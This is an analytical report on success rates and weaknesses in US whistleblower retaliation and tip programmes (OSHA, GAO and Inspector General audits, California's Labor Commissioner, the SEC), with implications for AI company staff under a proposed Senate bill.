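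The legal test does not explain the difference. Workers must meet the harder but-for test under the Occupational Safety and Health Act, yet 28% of determinations under it were positive in those eight years.

One possible reason is that workers with strong Sarbanes-Oxley claims and good lawyers may prefer a federal court to a slow agency, which would leave OSHA with weaker claims. These kick-outs made up 12% of determinations under that act and 2% under all laws. They could account for the whole gap, because the Sarbanes-Oxley rate would have been 33% if OSHA had decided all 136 kicked-out claims in the worker's favor. The true effect must be smaller, since some of those claims were surely weak.

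Screening may also have inflated the success rate under the safety law. At the time of GAO's study, OSHA could close a hopeless complaint under that law without docketing it if the worker agreed. OSHA had to docket hopeless Sarbanes-Oxley complaints unless the worker withdrew them, and the docketed ones counted as dismissals.

OSHA officials told GAO that one Sarbanes-Oxley case took as much work as two to six cases under the safety law, because investigators had to learn financial terminology, had little case law to guide them, and faced employers who hired more lawyers. A complaint from an AI company's employee would probably present all three difficulties, except that investigators would have to learn the terminology of model evaluation instead of finance.

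The aviation whistleblower law is another comparison, because the Senate's AI bill would use its procedure. From 2016 to 2023, 151 of 716 aviation determinations were positive, which is also 21%. Merit findings were more common, at 3%, and no aviation cases moved to federal court. If Congress passed the bill, a reasonable first guess is that one in five AI staff who filed complaints would get a positive determination from OSHA. That guess could easily be wrong, because the strongest claimants might use the bill's kick-out provision to move their cases to federal court.

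### GAO's check of the records

The reliability of OSHA's figures depends on its record-keeping. For its 2009 study, GAO checked OSHA's database against paper files, visited five of the agency's ten regional offices, and requested the documents behind every settlement in fiscal year 2007. It also surveyed all 70 whistleblower investigators, and 60 replied.

OSHA closed 1,864 complaints that year and recorded 390 of them, or 21%, as favorable to the worker. Of these, 371 were recorded as settlements, but OSHA could not produce a signed agreement for 58. GAO found from other documents that five of the 371 were actually dismissals and 18 were withdrawals, but it could not determine the outcome of another 25. Another 12 complaints went to the department's lawyers for possible litigation, and all were dismissed. With these corrections, the favorable share was about 19%.

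GAO's corrected figure is slightly high because its 355 favorable outcomes include 25 cases whose outcomes it could not determine. Without them, the share is 18%. Most of the settlement errors came from one region, and OSHA planned to replace the database in late 2010, so there is no good reason to subtract two or three points from the 2023 rate. For Sarbanes-Oxley complaints alone, GAO's corrected figure was 17%, the same as in 2023.

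GAO also found that OSHA's regions used different standards to screen complaints. The five regions it visited screened out about 590 complaints in total and investigated and closed 861. One region screened out 222 and investigated 163, while another screened out 2 and investigated 73. Strict screening raises a region's success rate without helping any worker, because the weak complaints are left out of the figures. Success rates therefore can't be fairly compared between regions, or between OSHA and another agency that screens complaints differently.

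### What a settlement is worth

More than nine in ten positive outcomes are settlements, and OSHA's tables do not give their value. A worker who gets her job back with full pay counts the same as one who settles for a small payment. GAO reviewed 288 agreements from 2007 and found that about 90% included a payment, ranging from $65 to $775,000.

The average settlement payment was $5,288 under the Occupational Safety and Health Act and $133,575 under Sarbanes-Oxley, about 25 times as much, although Sarbanes-Oxley claimants succeeded slightly less often. Their higher pay must explain part of the difference in payments. The comparison is encouraging for an AI researcher, but the sample included only 35 Sarbanes-Oxley agreements with payments, which ranged from $5,000 upward, and the amounts are almost twenty years old. Even the average might seem inadequate to a researcher with $2 million of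 equity at stake, as Daniel Kokotajlo had.

A settlement doesn't show whether the employer retaliated. A company may pay a few thousand dollars to end a weak claim because its lawyers would cost more, and a worker with a strong claim may accept too little because she needs money now.

### Appeals

OSHA's tables don't include the results of appeals to administrative law judges, who consider the evidence afresh. GAO counted 207 such appeals that ended in fiscal year 2007, including 99 under Sarbanes-Oxley. The worker won or settled in 71 (34%). Judges dismissed 60 on various grounds and another 21 for being late. Workers withdrew 34. They moved the remaining 21 to federal court because the judge had taken too long.

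The 34% covers appeals by employers as well as workers, so it does not measure a worker's chance of succeeding on appeal after OSHA dismisses her complaint. It does suggest that a worker who can afford to appeal a dismissal may still succeed. The average appeal took about nine months, and the longest took about three years.

Workers fared much worse at the next level, the Administrative Review Board. Of the 50 appeals it decided that year, four ended in settlements and none in an outright win for the worker. The board dismissed or denied 25, and in four others it overturned a judge's decision in the worker's favor. Some cases took more than five years at this stage alone.

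Workers who complain under the Occupational Safety and Health Act have only an internal review. Sixty-nine appealed to OSHA's Appeals Committee, which could not reverse a decision, only send the case back to the region. The committee turned down 68 of them, and the other worker withdrew while the region was reinvestigating.

### Training and equipment

Forty-five percent of investigators told GAO that their equipment did not meet the needs of the job. About 13% needed a laptop and 26% a portable printer. With a printer, an investigator can have a witness sign a statement right after the interview, whereas the witness may not return one sent by post. More than half had spent their own money on work equipment, supplies or transport, and one bought a laptop to attend the compulsory training course.

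OSHA's training course for investigators lasted two weeks and focused on the Occupational Safety and Health Act. Between a third and a half of the investigators who replied had received no specific training on Sarbanes-Oxley or the aviation law, and nearly three-quarters said they most needed more training on Sarbanes-Oxley. OSHA had recently redesigned the course to cover all its laws, but each region controlled its own training budget, and GAO doubted that all investigators could attend.

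Legal help was also uneven. GAO reported that specialised knowledge of many of the laws was not readily available within the Department of Labor, partly because other agencies enforce their main provisions. Supervisors worried that the lack of legal advice was harming the quality and speed of decisions. The gap would be wider under the Senate's AI bill because there is no AI regulator to supply the knowledge.

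GAO's evidence does not show that poor training caused the low success rate under Sarbanes-Oxley. GAO did not assess the quality of the investigations or whether the outcomes were right, and it did not compare trained investigators with untrained ones. The finding about laptops also dates from 2008. The finding about legal expertise is more likely to still apply, since OSHA now enforces 25 laws rather than 17.

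### California's Labor Commissioner

Most large American AI companies have their headquarters in California, where a worker can also take a retaliation complaint to the state Labor Commissioner. The office's *2019 Retaliation Complaint Report* combines outcomes for nearly four dozen state laws. One of them, the general whistleblower statute, accounted for 1,940 of the 5,327 violations alleged in the cases the office accepted that year.

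The office received 6,515 complaints in 2019 and accepted 2,336 for investigation. It issued 542 determinations, of which 60 were merit findings and 482 were dismissals. It also reached 478 settlements before any determination. The success rate again depends heavily on the calculation:

- Merit findings were 11% of determinations, far above OSHA's rate of about 1% on the same basis.
- Merit findings and settlements together came to 538, or about 22% of the 2,483 cases that the office closed. This is close to OSHA's 24%.
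- The same 538 were 53% of all merit findings, settlements and dismissals. That looks impressive, but it leaves out some 1,500 cases that workers withdrew or abandoned, or that the office closed for reasons such as lack of jurisdiction.
- They were 8% of the complaints received.

Some of these cases began in earlier years, so the percentages are approximate. The 22% and 24% figures may be similar only by coincidence, since the two agencies apply different laws to different complaints.

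The settlements totaled $4.2 million, or about $8,800 each. The 60 merit findings awarded workers about $2.1 million, or $35,000 each, roughly half of it for lost wages. But when the office wrote its report, only one of the 60 employers had complied with the determination. Ten cases had settled, one was close to settling, three were in court, and the office had yet to file suit in the remaining 45.

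The report gives separate results for two kinds of complaint. The office completed 70 investigations of threats to report workers to the immigration authorities, and half ended in a merit finding or a settlement. In one of these cases, the employer had put the threat in a letter. The office also completed 137 investigations of unequal pay, which can require an investigator to compare the duties and wages of many employees. These produced 27 settlements and no merit findings. The two groups differ in other ways too, but workers probably do better when the proof is a letter than when it is an analysis of company data. A researcher whose employer blames her dismissal on poor work would usually need such an analysis.

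The success rate may be higher now. According to the office's *Laws that Prohibit Retaliation and Discrimination*, one of the main statutes now presumes retaliation if an employer punishes a worker within 90 days of a protected act, unless the employer rebuts this. The workload has also grown. CalMatters (2023) reported that workers had filed an average of 706 retaliation claims a month in the previous year, about 30% more than in 2019.

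### Complaints the figures cannot describe

These statistics don't show how many complaints deserved to succeed. Of every 100 workers whose cases OSHA closed in 2023, about 24 won a favorable finding or got a settlement. If only 20 of the 100 had suffered retaliation, at least 4 succeeded who shouldn't have, but if 50 had, at least 26 of them got neither a finding nor a settlement. Filing is free and doesn't require a lawyer, so many claims are probably weak. But employers hold most of the evidence, so many good claims probably fail for lack of proof. Someone would have to review the case files to find out which effect is larger.

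The figures also leave out workers who never file. Some did not know they had a claim, missed a 30-day deadline, or believed a confidentiality agreement barred them from complaining. Others negotiated a private payment before filing or preferred to find a new job quietly. The figures can also miss cases in which the law prevents retaliation. OSHA has nothing to record, for example, when a company's lawyers talk a manager out of dismissing a tester who went to a regulator.

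Readers also cannot identify complaints against AI companies in these tables. OSHA publishes only totals for each law, a practice it attributes largely to the Privacy Act, a federal law on personal records. The totals do not name employers or industries, and no row is for AI. AI company staff might have brought several of the 114 Sarbanes-Oxley complaints that ended in 2023, or none. California's totals do not name employers either. OSHA publicises some of its merit findings, so a worker's victory over an AI company might become known. A dismissal probably would not, unless the worker took the matter further or spoke to the press.

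## Audits and studies of decisions: why so many complainants lose

Two sets of reviewers have examined the decisions and case files behind OSHA's outcome tables. In *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007), Richard Moberly studied decisions under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and recorded the reasons officials gave for rejecting complaints. The Labor Department's Inspector General has audited how thoroughly OSHA investigates.

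These audits and studies provide evidence on several possible explanations for why so many complainants lose. Workers may bring weak claims, or claims that belong under another law. Officials may read the law too strictly or demand too much proof. Investigations may be incomplete or too slow, and investigators may have too many cases or know too little about the subject. The remedy depends on which explanations are right. For example, hiring more investigators would not help a worker whose employer the law does not cover.

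### Three years of Sarbanes-Oxley decisions

Moberly, a law professor, obtained OSHA's decision letters through a freedom of information request and took administrative law judges' decisions from their website. He covered every complaint filed with OSHA from August 2002, soon after the act became law, to July 2005, and every decision by the judges up to June 2006. This gave him 491 complainants at OSHA and 237 before the judges, many of them the same people. He and his assistants recorded more than 100 details of each decision. When two coders classified the same OSHA decisions separately, they agreed about 96% of the time.

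OSHA ruled on 361 of the complaints and found for the worker in 13, or 3.6%. Another 57 complaints settled, and 72 workers withdrew theirs. The judges ruled on 93 cases and found for the worker in six, or 6.5%. The table shows the main grounds on which workers lost, as a share of the decisions that stated a ground. Many decisions stated more than one.

| Ground for rejecting the complaint | OSHA (324 decisions) | Judges (83 decisions) |
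|---|---|---|
| The worker filed too late | 19% | 34% |
| The law did not cover the employer | 15% | 29% |
| The law did not protect that kind of report | 18% | 24% |
| The worker had no reasonable belief in a violation | 6% | 14% |
| The report was not a contributing factor | 35% | 22% |
| The employer would have done the same anyway | 12% | 14% |

The last two grounds concern causation, and the others are legal conditions a worker must meet first. OSHA relied on at least one legal condition in two-thirds of its rejections, and the judges in 95% of theirs. Most workers who lost therefore lost at least partly for reasons unrelated to why their employer had punished them.

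### Weak claims or a strict reading of the law

OSHA told Moberly that the early complainants had been testing the outer limits of a new law. Corporate defence lawyers similarly told the Center for Public Integrity, an investigative news organisation, that employees rarely won partly because their complaints were weak (*Federal bureaucracy dismisses most Sarbanes-Oxley whistleblower claims*).

Good evidence supports this view. The act protects reports of mail, wire, bank and securities fraud, breaches of SEC rules, and breaches of federal law on fraud against shareholders. Moberly's team could identify the subject of the worker's report in 418 OSHA cases, and in 201 of them (48%) the worker had reported something that was neither fraud nor an accounting problem. One worker had reported that a company was releasing sludge water into the groundwater. The company may well have punished him for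 it, but the act did not cover his report. An agency that lets anyone file free of charge and without a lawyer must reject many claims like this, so its low success rate is partly a result of being open to all. The 48% may be too high, though, because the coders had to rely on officials' descriptions of what workers had reported.

There is also good evidence that officials were strict. Workers had 90 days to file, and the judges rejected 28 complaints as late, 13 of which arrived between 90 and 180 days after the punishment. In one case, the judge dismissed a complaint as late even though the worker had agreed not to file during settlement talks and the company had agreed not to object to the delay. Officials excused a late filing only once, for a woman who was two days late because she had first gone to the wrong agencies. She later won before a judge, but the Administrative Review Board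 reversed the decision for another reason.

Officials could be equally strict about what a worker had reported. One judge accepted that a gas company employee had properly reported accounting irregularities, but rejected the claim because the employee had not linked them to fraud against shareholders. In 2007 the board ruled against a chief financial officer who had reported accounting errors that inflated his employer's earnings. It held that he could not reasonably have believed the errors broke securities law.

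That ruling should worry AI researchers. The finance chief presumably understood the accounts better than the officials who judged him, but he lost on the question of what the law required. A researcher could likewise be right that a model failed a safety test and still lose because she misunderstood when the company had to report the failure.

Another judge ruled more broadly, protecting a worker who had reported a colleague for using company time and materials to make sculptures for retiring co-workers. The judge reasoned that the colleague had surely used the mail or telephone for his sculpture business, so his conduct could be mail or wire fraud.

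Moberly checked OSHA's explanation, that early complainants were only testing the limits of the law, against the trend in decisions. If it were right, later workers and their lawyers should have learned from the defeats, and fewer cases should have failed on legal conditions. Instead, OSHA rejected a growing share of cases because they fell outside the act's coverage. In fiscal year 2006 it resolved 159 cases, and no worker won. By the end of June 2010, according to the Center for Public Integrity, the Labor Department had upheld 25 claims and dismissed 1,066. If this count is comparable with Moberly's, about 12 of the 730 rulings after his period favored the worker, or 1.6%. In July 2011 the Center for Public Integrity (2011) still put the rate below 2%.

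This test is less decisive than it looks, partly because most workers file such a complaint only once and have little chance to learn from other people's mistakes. The board was also narrowing the law during those years, so some claims that might have succeeded in 2003 would have failed in 2006. Either a steady supply of unsuitable claims or an increasingly strict board would produce the pattern Moberly found.

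Later changes in the law provide a better test because they removed several of the obstacles. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 doubled the filing period to 180 days and made clear that Sarbanes-Oxley covers many subsidiaries of listed companies. In *Sylvester v. Parexel* (2011), the board stopped requiring workers to tie their reports so closely to shareholder fraud. The Supreme Court held in *Lawson v. FMR* (2014) that Sarbanes-Oxley also protects employees of a listed company's private contractors.

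From 2016 to 2023, OSHA found merit in only 2.6% of the cases it decided under the act, either by a merit finding or by a dismissal, compared with 3.6% in Moberly's period. This suggests that those obstacles were not the main reason workers lost. The share of all cases that ended in a merit finding or a settlement rose from 14% to 21%. Employers may have become more willing to settle once the law covered more people. OSHA also began offering mediation nationwide in fiscal year 2015, which could account for some of the increase.

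The Senate's AI bill would avoid some of these problems, because it covers contractors and is not limited to fraud. But it would bring back the 90-day deadline that Congress extended to 180 days for Sarbanes-Oxley. A worker who spends three months negotiating with her employer could lose her claim, although the shorter deadline would probably have little effect on the overall success rate. OSHA rejected 61 of the complaints in Moberly's study at least partly for lateness. If 46% of them arrived within 180 days, the same share as in the judges' late cases, a 180-day deadline would have made about 28 of them timely, and at the usual success rate about one of those workers would have won.

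### The burden of proof

In 121 of the cases Moberly studied, the worker had apparently met every other legal condition, and OSHA had only to decide whether the report had caused the punishment. The act's contributing-factor test favors workers on this question, yet they won only 13 of the 121 cases, or 11%. In 84 cases, OSHA found that the worker had not shown that the report was a contributing factor or that the employer had not known of the report. In the other 37, the employer needed clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished the worker even without the report, and OSHA accepted the employer's case in 24. The judges decided nine cases on causation alone, and workers won five.

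Moberly concluded that OSHA was probably misapplying the test, and he identified several ways in which this could have happened:

- OSHA's manual explained investigations with examples from the Occupational Safety and Health Act, which sets a harder test for workers.
- Investigators could not compel employers to produce documents or witnesses in Sarbanes-Oxley cases.
- Employers could meet investigators to dispute their conclusions, but workers had no equivalent right.
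- Until April 2006, workers did not necessarily see the employer's response to their complaint.

The decision letters are consistent with this explanation. When OSHA rejected a claim on causation alone, it cited the worker's bad behavior in 48% of cases and poor performance in 44%. It discussed the timing of the punishment in only 6%, and whether the employer had followed its usual disciplinary procedure in 4%. An employer's statement would normally stress the worker's faults, whereas an investigator has to look for evidence about timing and procedure. A short letter may leave out things the investigator checked, though.

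But a low success rate does not prove that OSHA used the wrong test, because strong cases often settle before a ruling and leave the weaker ones to be decided. Counting all 57 settled cases as wins on causation would raise the success rate from 11% to 39%. The true figure must be lower than 39%, since some employers pay to end weak claims, but nobody knows how much lower. The judges' nine cases are also too few to be a reliable standard.

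Competent investigators can also disagree about causation. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *Region IX Whistleblower Protection Program Complaints Were Not Complete or Timely* (2020) describes a case in which an investigator and a supervisor drew different conclusions from the same facts. The auditors considered both "logical and reasoned opinions". Neither the investigator nor the supervisor had examined whether the employer disciplined the complainants more harshly than its policy required for others, which might have settled the matter.

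In another case the auditors reviewed, the department's lawyers concluded the complaint was unsuitable for litigation, and OSHA dismissed it. A complaint can give reasonable cause to suspect retaliation and still look too weak to a lawyer who would have to prove it at trial. If the lawyers' judgement often decides cases, workers face a harder test than the one in OSHA's manual.

Even a large error of this kind would explain only part of the low success rate. If OSHA had ruled for workers in the 121 causation cases as often as the judges did in their nine, the overall success rate would have been five times as high, but still only 19% (about 67 of OSHA's 361 rulings).

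In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the Supreme Court confirmed that the worker's burden is meant to be light, holding that a Sarbanes-Oxley claimant need not prove that the employer intended to retaliate. The ruling should help AI staff if Congress passes the Senate bill, which uses the same test. But Moberly thought in 2007 that Sarbanes-Oxley was already clear on the burden of proof, so clearer law may not change what investigators do.

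### Incomplete investigations

The Inspector General has audited the quality of OSHA's retaliation investigations at least three times. Each time, auditors took the essential steps of an investigation from OSHA's manual and checked whether the case files showed that investigators had completed them.

| Audit | Sample | Investigations missing at least one step |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 172 investigations in four regions, under three laws including Sarbanes-Oxley | 80% (estimate) |
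| 2015 | 132 investigations in three regions | 18% |
| 2020 | 75 investigations, all but one from Region IX | 96% |

OSHA's investigations probably improved and then worsened less sharply than these percentages suggest. The audits covered different regions and sampled cases differently, and the Office of Inspector General warns that their results are not statistically comparable.

Region IX, which includes California, is the most relevant to AI companies. The audit there began after a former OSHA investigator alleged that the region was failing to protect whistleblowers. The auditors examined 15 cases that the investigator had complained about and 60 chosen at random from the region's investigations between October 2010 and September 2018. At least 57 of the 60 random cases must have had a gap, so the disputed cases alone do not explain the 96% figure. The auditors did not generalize their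 results to all of the region's cases.

They looked for eight steps, and a single gap in any of them counted against the investigation:

| Step | Cases with a gap, out of 75 |
|---|---|
| Supervisor's review | 54 |
| Finding and contacting witnesses | 40 |
| Contact with the worker | 37 |
| Addressing the elements of retaliation | 20 |
| Contact with the employer | 16 |
| Coordination with other agencies | 16 |
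| Telling the parties about their right to appeal | 2 |
| Telling the parties the decision | 0 |

Some of the gaps were less serious than others. Only two of the 37 errors in contacting the worker were failures to get the details of her allegation. The rest were lapses such as not collecting her documents, not letting her rebut the employer's account, or not staying in touch with her.

OSHA agreed with 59% of the errors the auditors found. It argued that another 26% did not matter because the worker had settled, withdrawn or stopped cooperating. The auditors replied that OSHA had had plenty of time to complete the basic steps it missed, since those cases had been open for an average of 613 days. The remaining disputes were mostly about unusual facts. In one, OSHA said technical difficulties had prevented it from interviewing witnesses in Thailand, but the case file showed that only the complainant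 was there and that OSHA had not tried to contact the witnesses.

The failure to contact witnesses probably hurts workers most. Suppose a dismissed AI tester says that two colleagues heard her manager complain about the report she made to a regulator. If nobody interviews them, the investigator has only her word against a written statement by the company's lawyers, and she may fail to show that the report was a contributing factor in her dismissal. An employer needs witnesses less because it usually has records to support its account.

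The auditors could not say whether complete investigations would have changed any outcomes, because nobody knew what the missing witnesses would have said. Only three investigations in the sample were complete, too few to usefully compare their results with those of the incomplete ones. The auditors found no evidence that OSHA had favored employers, but they based this largely on the tone of its letters and on whether it had granted reasonable extensions. Those checks could miss an investigator who wrote politely to both sides but accepted the employer's account too readily.

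The former investigator made 72 specific claims about the 15 cases. The auditors rejected 47, could not verify 24 and found some merit in one. The investigator declined to be interviewed, and many of the claims were disagreements with a supervisor over the evidence. The audit therefore supports the charge of poor work much better than the charge of misconduct.

### Delay and caseload

OSHA has 30, 60 or 90 days to decide a retaliation complaint, depending on the statute. In the Region IX audit, 66 of the 75 investigations (88%) took longer, by an average of 634 days. Excluding the disputed cases, which were slower than the rest, 52 of 60 were late, by an average of about 580 days. The 2015 audit found that 72% of investigations nationwide were late, by an average of 163 days.

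OSHA told the auditors that the deadlines were unrealistic and that courts did not penalise it for missing them. In 2015 the Inspector General recommended a process for balancing speed against quality, but OSHA had not put one in place by July 2020. OSHA did try to reduce the backlog. In October 2016 it set up a team to find out what it had known about complaints by staff of the bank Wells Fargo, and how cases could stay open for so long. The team started with Region IX and sent 45 of the region's old cases to investigators elsewhere. The region closed 290 cases in fiscal year 2017, which began that October, up from 100 the year before.

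Heavy caseloads are the obvious explanation for the delays. From fiscal year 2012 to 2018, Region IX investigators averaged 54 open cases each, twice the national average of 27. One OSHA employee told the auditors that an investigator could handle up to 20 efficiently, and another cited a 2009 study that recommended six to eight.

Region IX had about 5% of OSHA's whistleblower investigators and received about 5% of new complaints, so it was not short of staff compared with other regions. But it averaged only four investigators, so a few departures could overwhelm the office. In 2015 the number fell from six to three, and the average caseload reached 87. Eight staff members knew of regional targets for closing cases. Staff said they felt pressure to meet the targets, and that one supervisor posted the weekly totals on an office window. The auditors found no evidence that managers had told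 anyone to close a case without investigating.

A long delay can defeat a good claim. Witnesses leave the company or forget what they heard, and a worker who has found another job may stop answering the investigator's letters. A worker who wins after two years may not want her old job back, and the AI model she warned about may be obsolete.

Delay may make the problem worse, but it cannot be the main cause, because workers lost just as often when investigations were much quicker. Moberly reports that the average Sarbanes-Oxley investigation took 92 days in fiscal year 2003 and 127 days in 2005. Both averages exceeded the 60-day limit but were far shorter than the delays in Region IX, and OSHA still ruled for the worker in only 3.6% of its decisions.

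The evidence on caseload is less clear. The 2010 audit reported that heavy caseloads made investigations slower and worse, and that regions with the heaviest loads took at least twice as long. But Region IX was overloaded throughout the later audit, so its results cannot show whether a lighter load would have led to better investigations or more wins. A more direct test would compare success rates between busy and less busy investigators, allowing for the regional differences in screening that GAO found, but nobody appears to have done this.

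If OSHA handled complaints as slowly as it did the Region IX cases, most workers could use the Senate bill's kick-out provision to go to court long before OSHA finished. That would help workers with savings and a lawyer, but those with neither would have to wait for an investigator with 50 other cases.

### Does technical knowledge matter?

None of the three audits appears to give a lack of technical knowledge as a reason workers lose. The Office of Inspector General lists the recommendations from all three, and the closest to this subject, from 2010, was that OSHA train supervisors in the legal and "highly technical issues unique to whistleblower investigations". The wording suggests skill in investigating retaliation rather than knowledge of aircraft, accounts or software. The "technical" courses that OSHA later required covered interviewing, legal concepts, settlement negotiations and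 report writing.

The Region IX audit could hardly have detected a lack of technical knowledge. None of the eight steps tests whether the investigator understood the subject of the worker's report. An investigator who interviewed every witness but misunderstood them all could still pass. The auditors confirmed that investigators had taken their required courses, but did not assess the quality of those courses.

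Moberly comes closer to blaming a lack of expertise. Sarbanes-Oxley cases made up about 13% of OSHA's whistleblower caseload, but the agency received no extra money to hire investigators who knew securities law. It had to hand out books on the subject to its staff. Moberly suggests that the lack of resources may have led investigators to take shortcuts. When commentators questioned whether a workplace safety agency could handle corporate fraud, OSHA replied that it already administered thirteen other whistleblower laws. That answer is fair for deciding whether a report led to retaliation, which takes the same skills in every industry, but it is less convincing for deciding whether an accountant's suspicion of fraud was reasonable.

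Two of Moberly's findings count against expertise as the main explanation. The judges were lawyers rather than accountants, yet when causation was the only issue left, workers did much better before them than at OSHA. The judges could also hear witnesses cross-examined, and they cited witness credibility in all five wins that followed a hearing. So the hearing may have helped workers more than any knowledge of finance.

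From fiscal year 2003 to 2005, workers won 19 of the 194 aviation cases that OSHA decided (10%), but only 4 of the 140 nuclear cases (3%). OSHA investigated both under the same test of causation. Both industries are technical, so the gap suggests that technical difficulty alone does not explain how often workers lose. However, the numbers are small, and the claims may have differed in other ways.

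These audits did not find that AI staff will lose because OSHA's investigators do not understand AI, so that argument is an inference. It is most plausible when an employer blames the employee's poor performance, as many did in Moberly's causation cases, because the investigator then has to judge the quality of technical work.

Written guidance could help, but OSHA has been slow to produce it for new laws. The 2015 audit found that the manual did not explain the specific requirements of five recent whistleblower laws. One was the Affordable Care Act, a 2010 health insurance law. OSHA had still not issued a guide to its whistleblower provision when the Inspector General reported in November 2020. Investigators could face a similar wait for guidance on an AI law.

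An investigator without AI expertise can learn a good deal about a dismissed researcher's work by asking colleagues whether they had found errors in it, whether managers had complained about it before the disclosure, and how the company had treated similar mistakes by others. The auditors found failures to identify or contact witnesses in more than half of the Region IX cases.

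## The record of specialist whistleblower programmes

Some American regulators that supervise one industry or enforce one field of law have their own whistleblower offices, referred to here as specialist programmes. The SEC has one for financial markets, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for aviation, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for nuclear power and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) for tax. Their staff understand the subject of a disclosure far better than an OSHA investigator would. If the main weakness of general-purpose agencies is that they lack expertise, these programmes should do clearly better.

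The comparison is difficult because the specialists mostly examine disclosures, while a worker dismissed for making one usually has to take her retaliation complaint to OSHA or a court. The specialists' results are therefore good evidence of how experts use disclosures, but only weak evidence of how they would decide retaliation complaints.

### How the SEC sorts its tips

The SEC accepts disclosures, which it calls tips, through an online portal from anyone, including investors, competitors and market observers with no connection to the company. If a tip leads to a successful enforcement action with more than $1 million in penalties and repayments, the sender can receive 10% to 30% of the money collected. The award comes from a fund that lawbreakers pay into.

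The SEC's Office of Market Intelligence, rather than its Office of the Whistleblower, triages all tips from the public and other agencies, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024). The whistleblower office had 18 attorneys in September 2024, who spent much of their time deciding who deserved an award. They also advised investigators on retaliation and on contracts that silence staff, and ran a telephone hotline. The office returned more than 3,000 calls that fiscal year, usually within three business days. Many callers asked how to qualify for an award, how the SEC would protect their identity, or whether they had the right agency.

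The SEC (2024) told Senator Grassley in a letter that its Office of Market Intelligence, which triages tips, had 22 attorneys, three accountants, three market surveillance specialists, six IT specialists and two analysts in April 2024, besides managers and an assistant. Two more attorneys were on loan from other parts of the SEC. The office processed over 40,000 tips, complaints and referrals in fiscal year 2023. If the 30 attorneys, accountants and market specialists shared the reading equally, each handled about 1,300 a year, or five every working day.

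Lawyers therefore do most of the sorting even at an expert regulator, alongside a few specialists. This suits the SEC because many tips allege familiar kinds of fraud. In fiscal year 2025 the most common categories were market manipulation (28%) and fraudulent offerings of investments (27%), according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). A lawyer who has read hundreds of tips about fake investment schemes can probably recognise a credible tip quickly. An AI receiving body would need a higher proportion of technical readers, at least at first, because nobody has comparable experience with reports about dangerous model evaluations.

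The SEC sends promising tips to its Division of Enforcement, which can open an investigation, or its Division of Examinations, which can inspect a firm that the SEC regulates. An inspection may later lead to an enforcement action. Staff in both divisions talk to the whistleblower directly when they need to.

Investigators get some of the expertise they need from these conversations. In one fiscal year 2025 case, a whistleblower helped SEC investigators understand complicated transactions among numerous companies, identified the important witnesses and documents, and helped prepare subpoenas. The SEC credited this person with saving its staff significant time. An AI tester could do the same for a state attorney general's office by explaining which test logs to demand and what a normal result would have looked like, but the office would still need someone who could tell whether the tester was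 right.

The whistleblower in that case received no money, because the SEC had not collected any when it made its final order.

Outsiders cannot easily check how well the SEC sorts tips. By law, SEC staff may not disclose information that could reasonably reveal a whistleblower's identity, with some exceptions. When the SEC publishes a decision on an award, it typically removes the name of the enforcement action and the award percentage. This secrecy protects people who might otherwise lose their careers, but it also keeps researchers from tracing a tip to its result.

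The SEC's inspector general can see more of how the agency handles tips. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *The SEC Can Further Strengthen the Tips Complaints and Referrals Program* (2021) made five recommendations about managing tips, and the agency agreed with them. The office's audit *SEC's Whistleblower Program* (2022) made eight more. According to the agency's letter, these were meant to make the programme more efficient, prepare it for growth, and improve its data and its communication with outsiders. By June 2024 the inspector general had accepted the agency's response to all eight. The SEC's annual reports for 2024 and 2025 do not include the figure that would best measure triage, which is how often reviewers set aside a tip that later proved correct.

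### Two people and 14,000 tips

According to the SEC's annual report for fiscal year 2024, the agency received about 24,980 whistleblower tips, more than 14,000 of them from two individuals, and made awards to 47 people. The same two individuals sent nearly 7,000 tips the year before and about 12,000 the year after.

| Fiscal year | Whistleblower tips | From the two repeat senders | From everyone else | People who received awards | Total awarded |
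|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 18,354 | Nearly 7,000 | About 11,400 | 68 | Nearly $600 million |
| 2024 | About 24,980 | Over 14,000 | Under 11,000 | 47 | Over $255 million |
| 2025 | About 27,000 | About 12,000 | About 15,000 | 48 | Over $60 million |
| 2026 | About 26,000 | – | – | 65 | Over $158 million |

The 2026 figures come from the National Law Review's *2026 SEC Enforcement Results* (2026). Smoak's *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (2026) gives the same number of awards, taken from the SEC's annual report of 16 November, which Smoak describes as thin on details.

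In its letter to Grassley, the SEC described 2023 as a year of "unprecedented" public participation, with nearly 50% more tips than the previous record of 12,322. Without the two repeat senders, the 2023 total was below that record. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2024) also questioned whether 2024 was a record year. The underlying growth seems to have come in 2025, when tips from everyone else rose by more than a third while the published total rose by only 8%.

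Tips sent in large numbers by one person can still be useful, and the SEC has not said how many of these were, but someone has to sort them. The SEC can permanently bar a person who files three or more frivolous award claims, and it barred one person in 2024 and five in 2025. That power covers only award claims, so it would not stop someone who sent thousands of tips and never asked for an award.

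A new AI channel would be more vulnerable to this problem because it would receive far fewer reports. If California's Attorney General received 60 reports from covered employees in a year and one employee had sent 40 of them, the total would badly mislead the legislature. Publishing the number of senders beside the number of reports would prevent this without identifying anyone.

### Awards are not a success rate

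The SEC had 47 award recipients and 24,980 tips in 2024, a ratio of 0.2%. OSHA's rate of positive outcomes was 24%, so SEC whistleblowers might appear about a hundred times less likely to succeed. Excluding tips from the two repeat senders raises the SEC's figure only to 0.4%.

These percentages measure unrelated things. OSHA decides whether an employer punished a worker unlawfully. The SEC pays awards for useful information, and about 38% of the people who received one in 2024 had never worked for the company concerned. Someone who gives the SEC an accurate and valuable tip may also receive no award, for example if the resulting penalty is too small to qualify (such as $900,000), if examiners persuade the firm to correct the problem, or if the SEC already had the information.

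The numerator and the denominator also cover different people. The SEC makes an award only after it has investigated the case, won or settled it, and considered the claim, so most of the 47 recipients probably sent their tips in earlier years. OSHA's 24%, by contrast, is a share of the cases it closed in the same year.

Between October 2020 and April 2024, the SEC issued 854 final orders on whistleblower award claims and granted 305 of them, or 36%. This rate is of limited use for comparison because people apply only after the SEC has announced a successful action worth over $1 million, and some applicants have no real connection with the case. The SEC denies claims when, for instance, its investigators never received or used the person's information. A higher grant rate could therefore reflect better tips or just fewer claims from people unconnected with the case.

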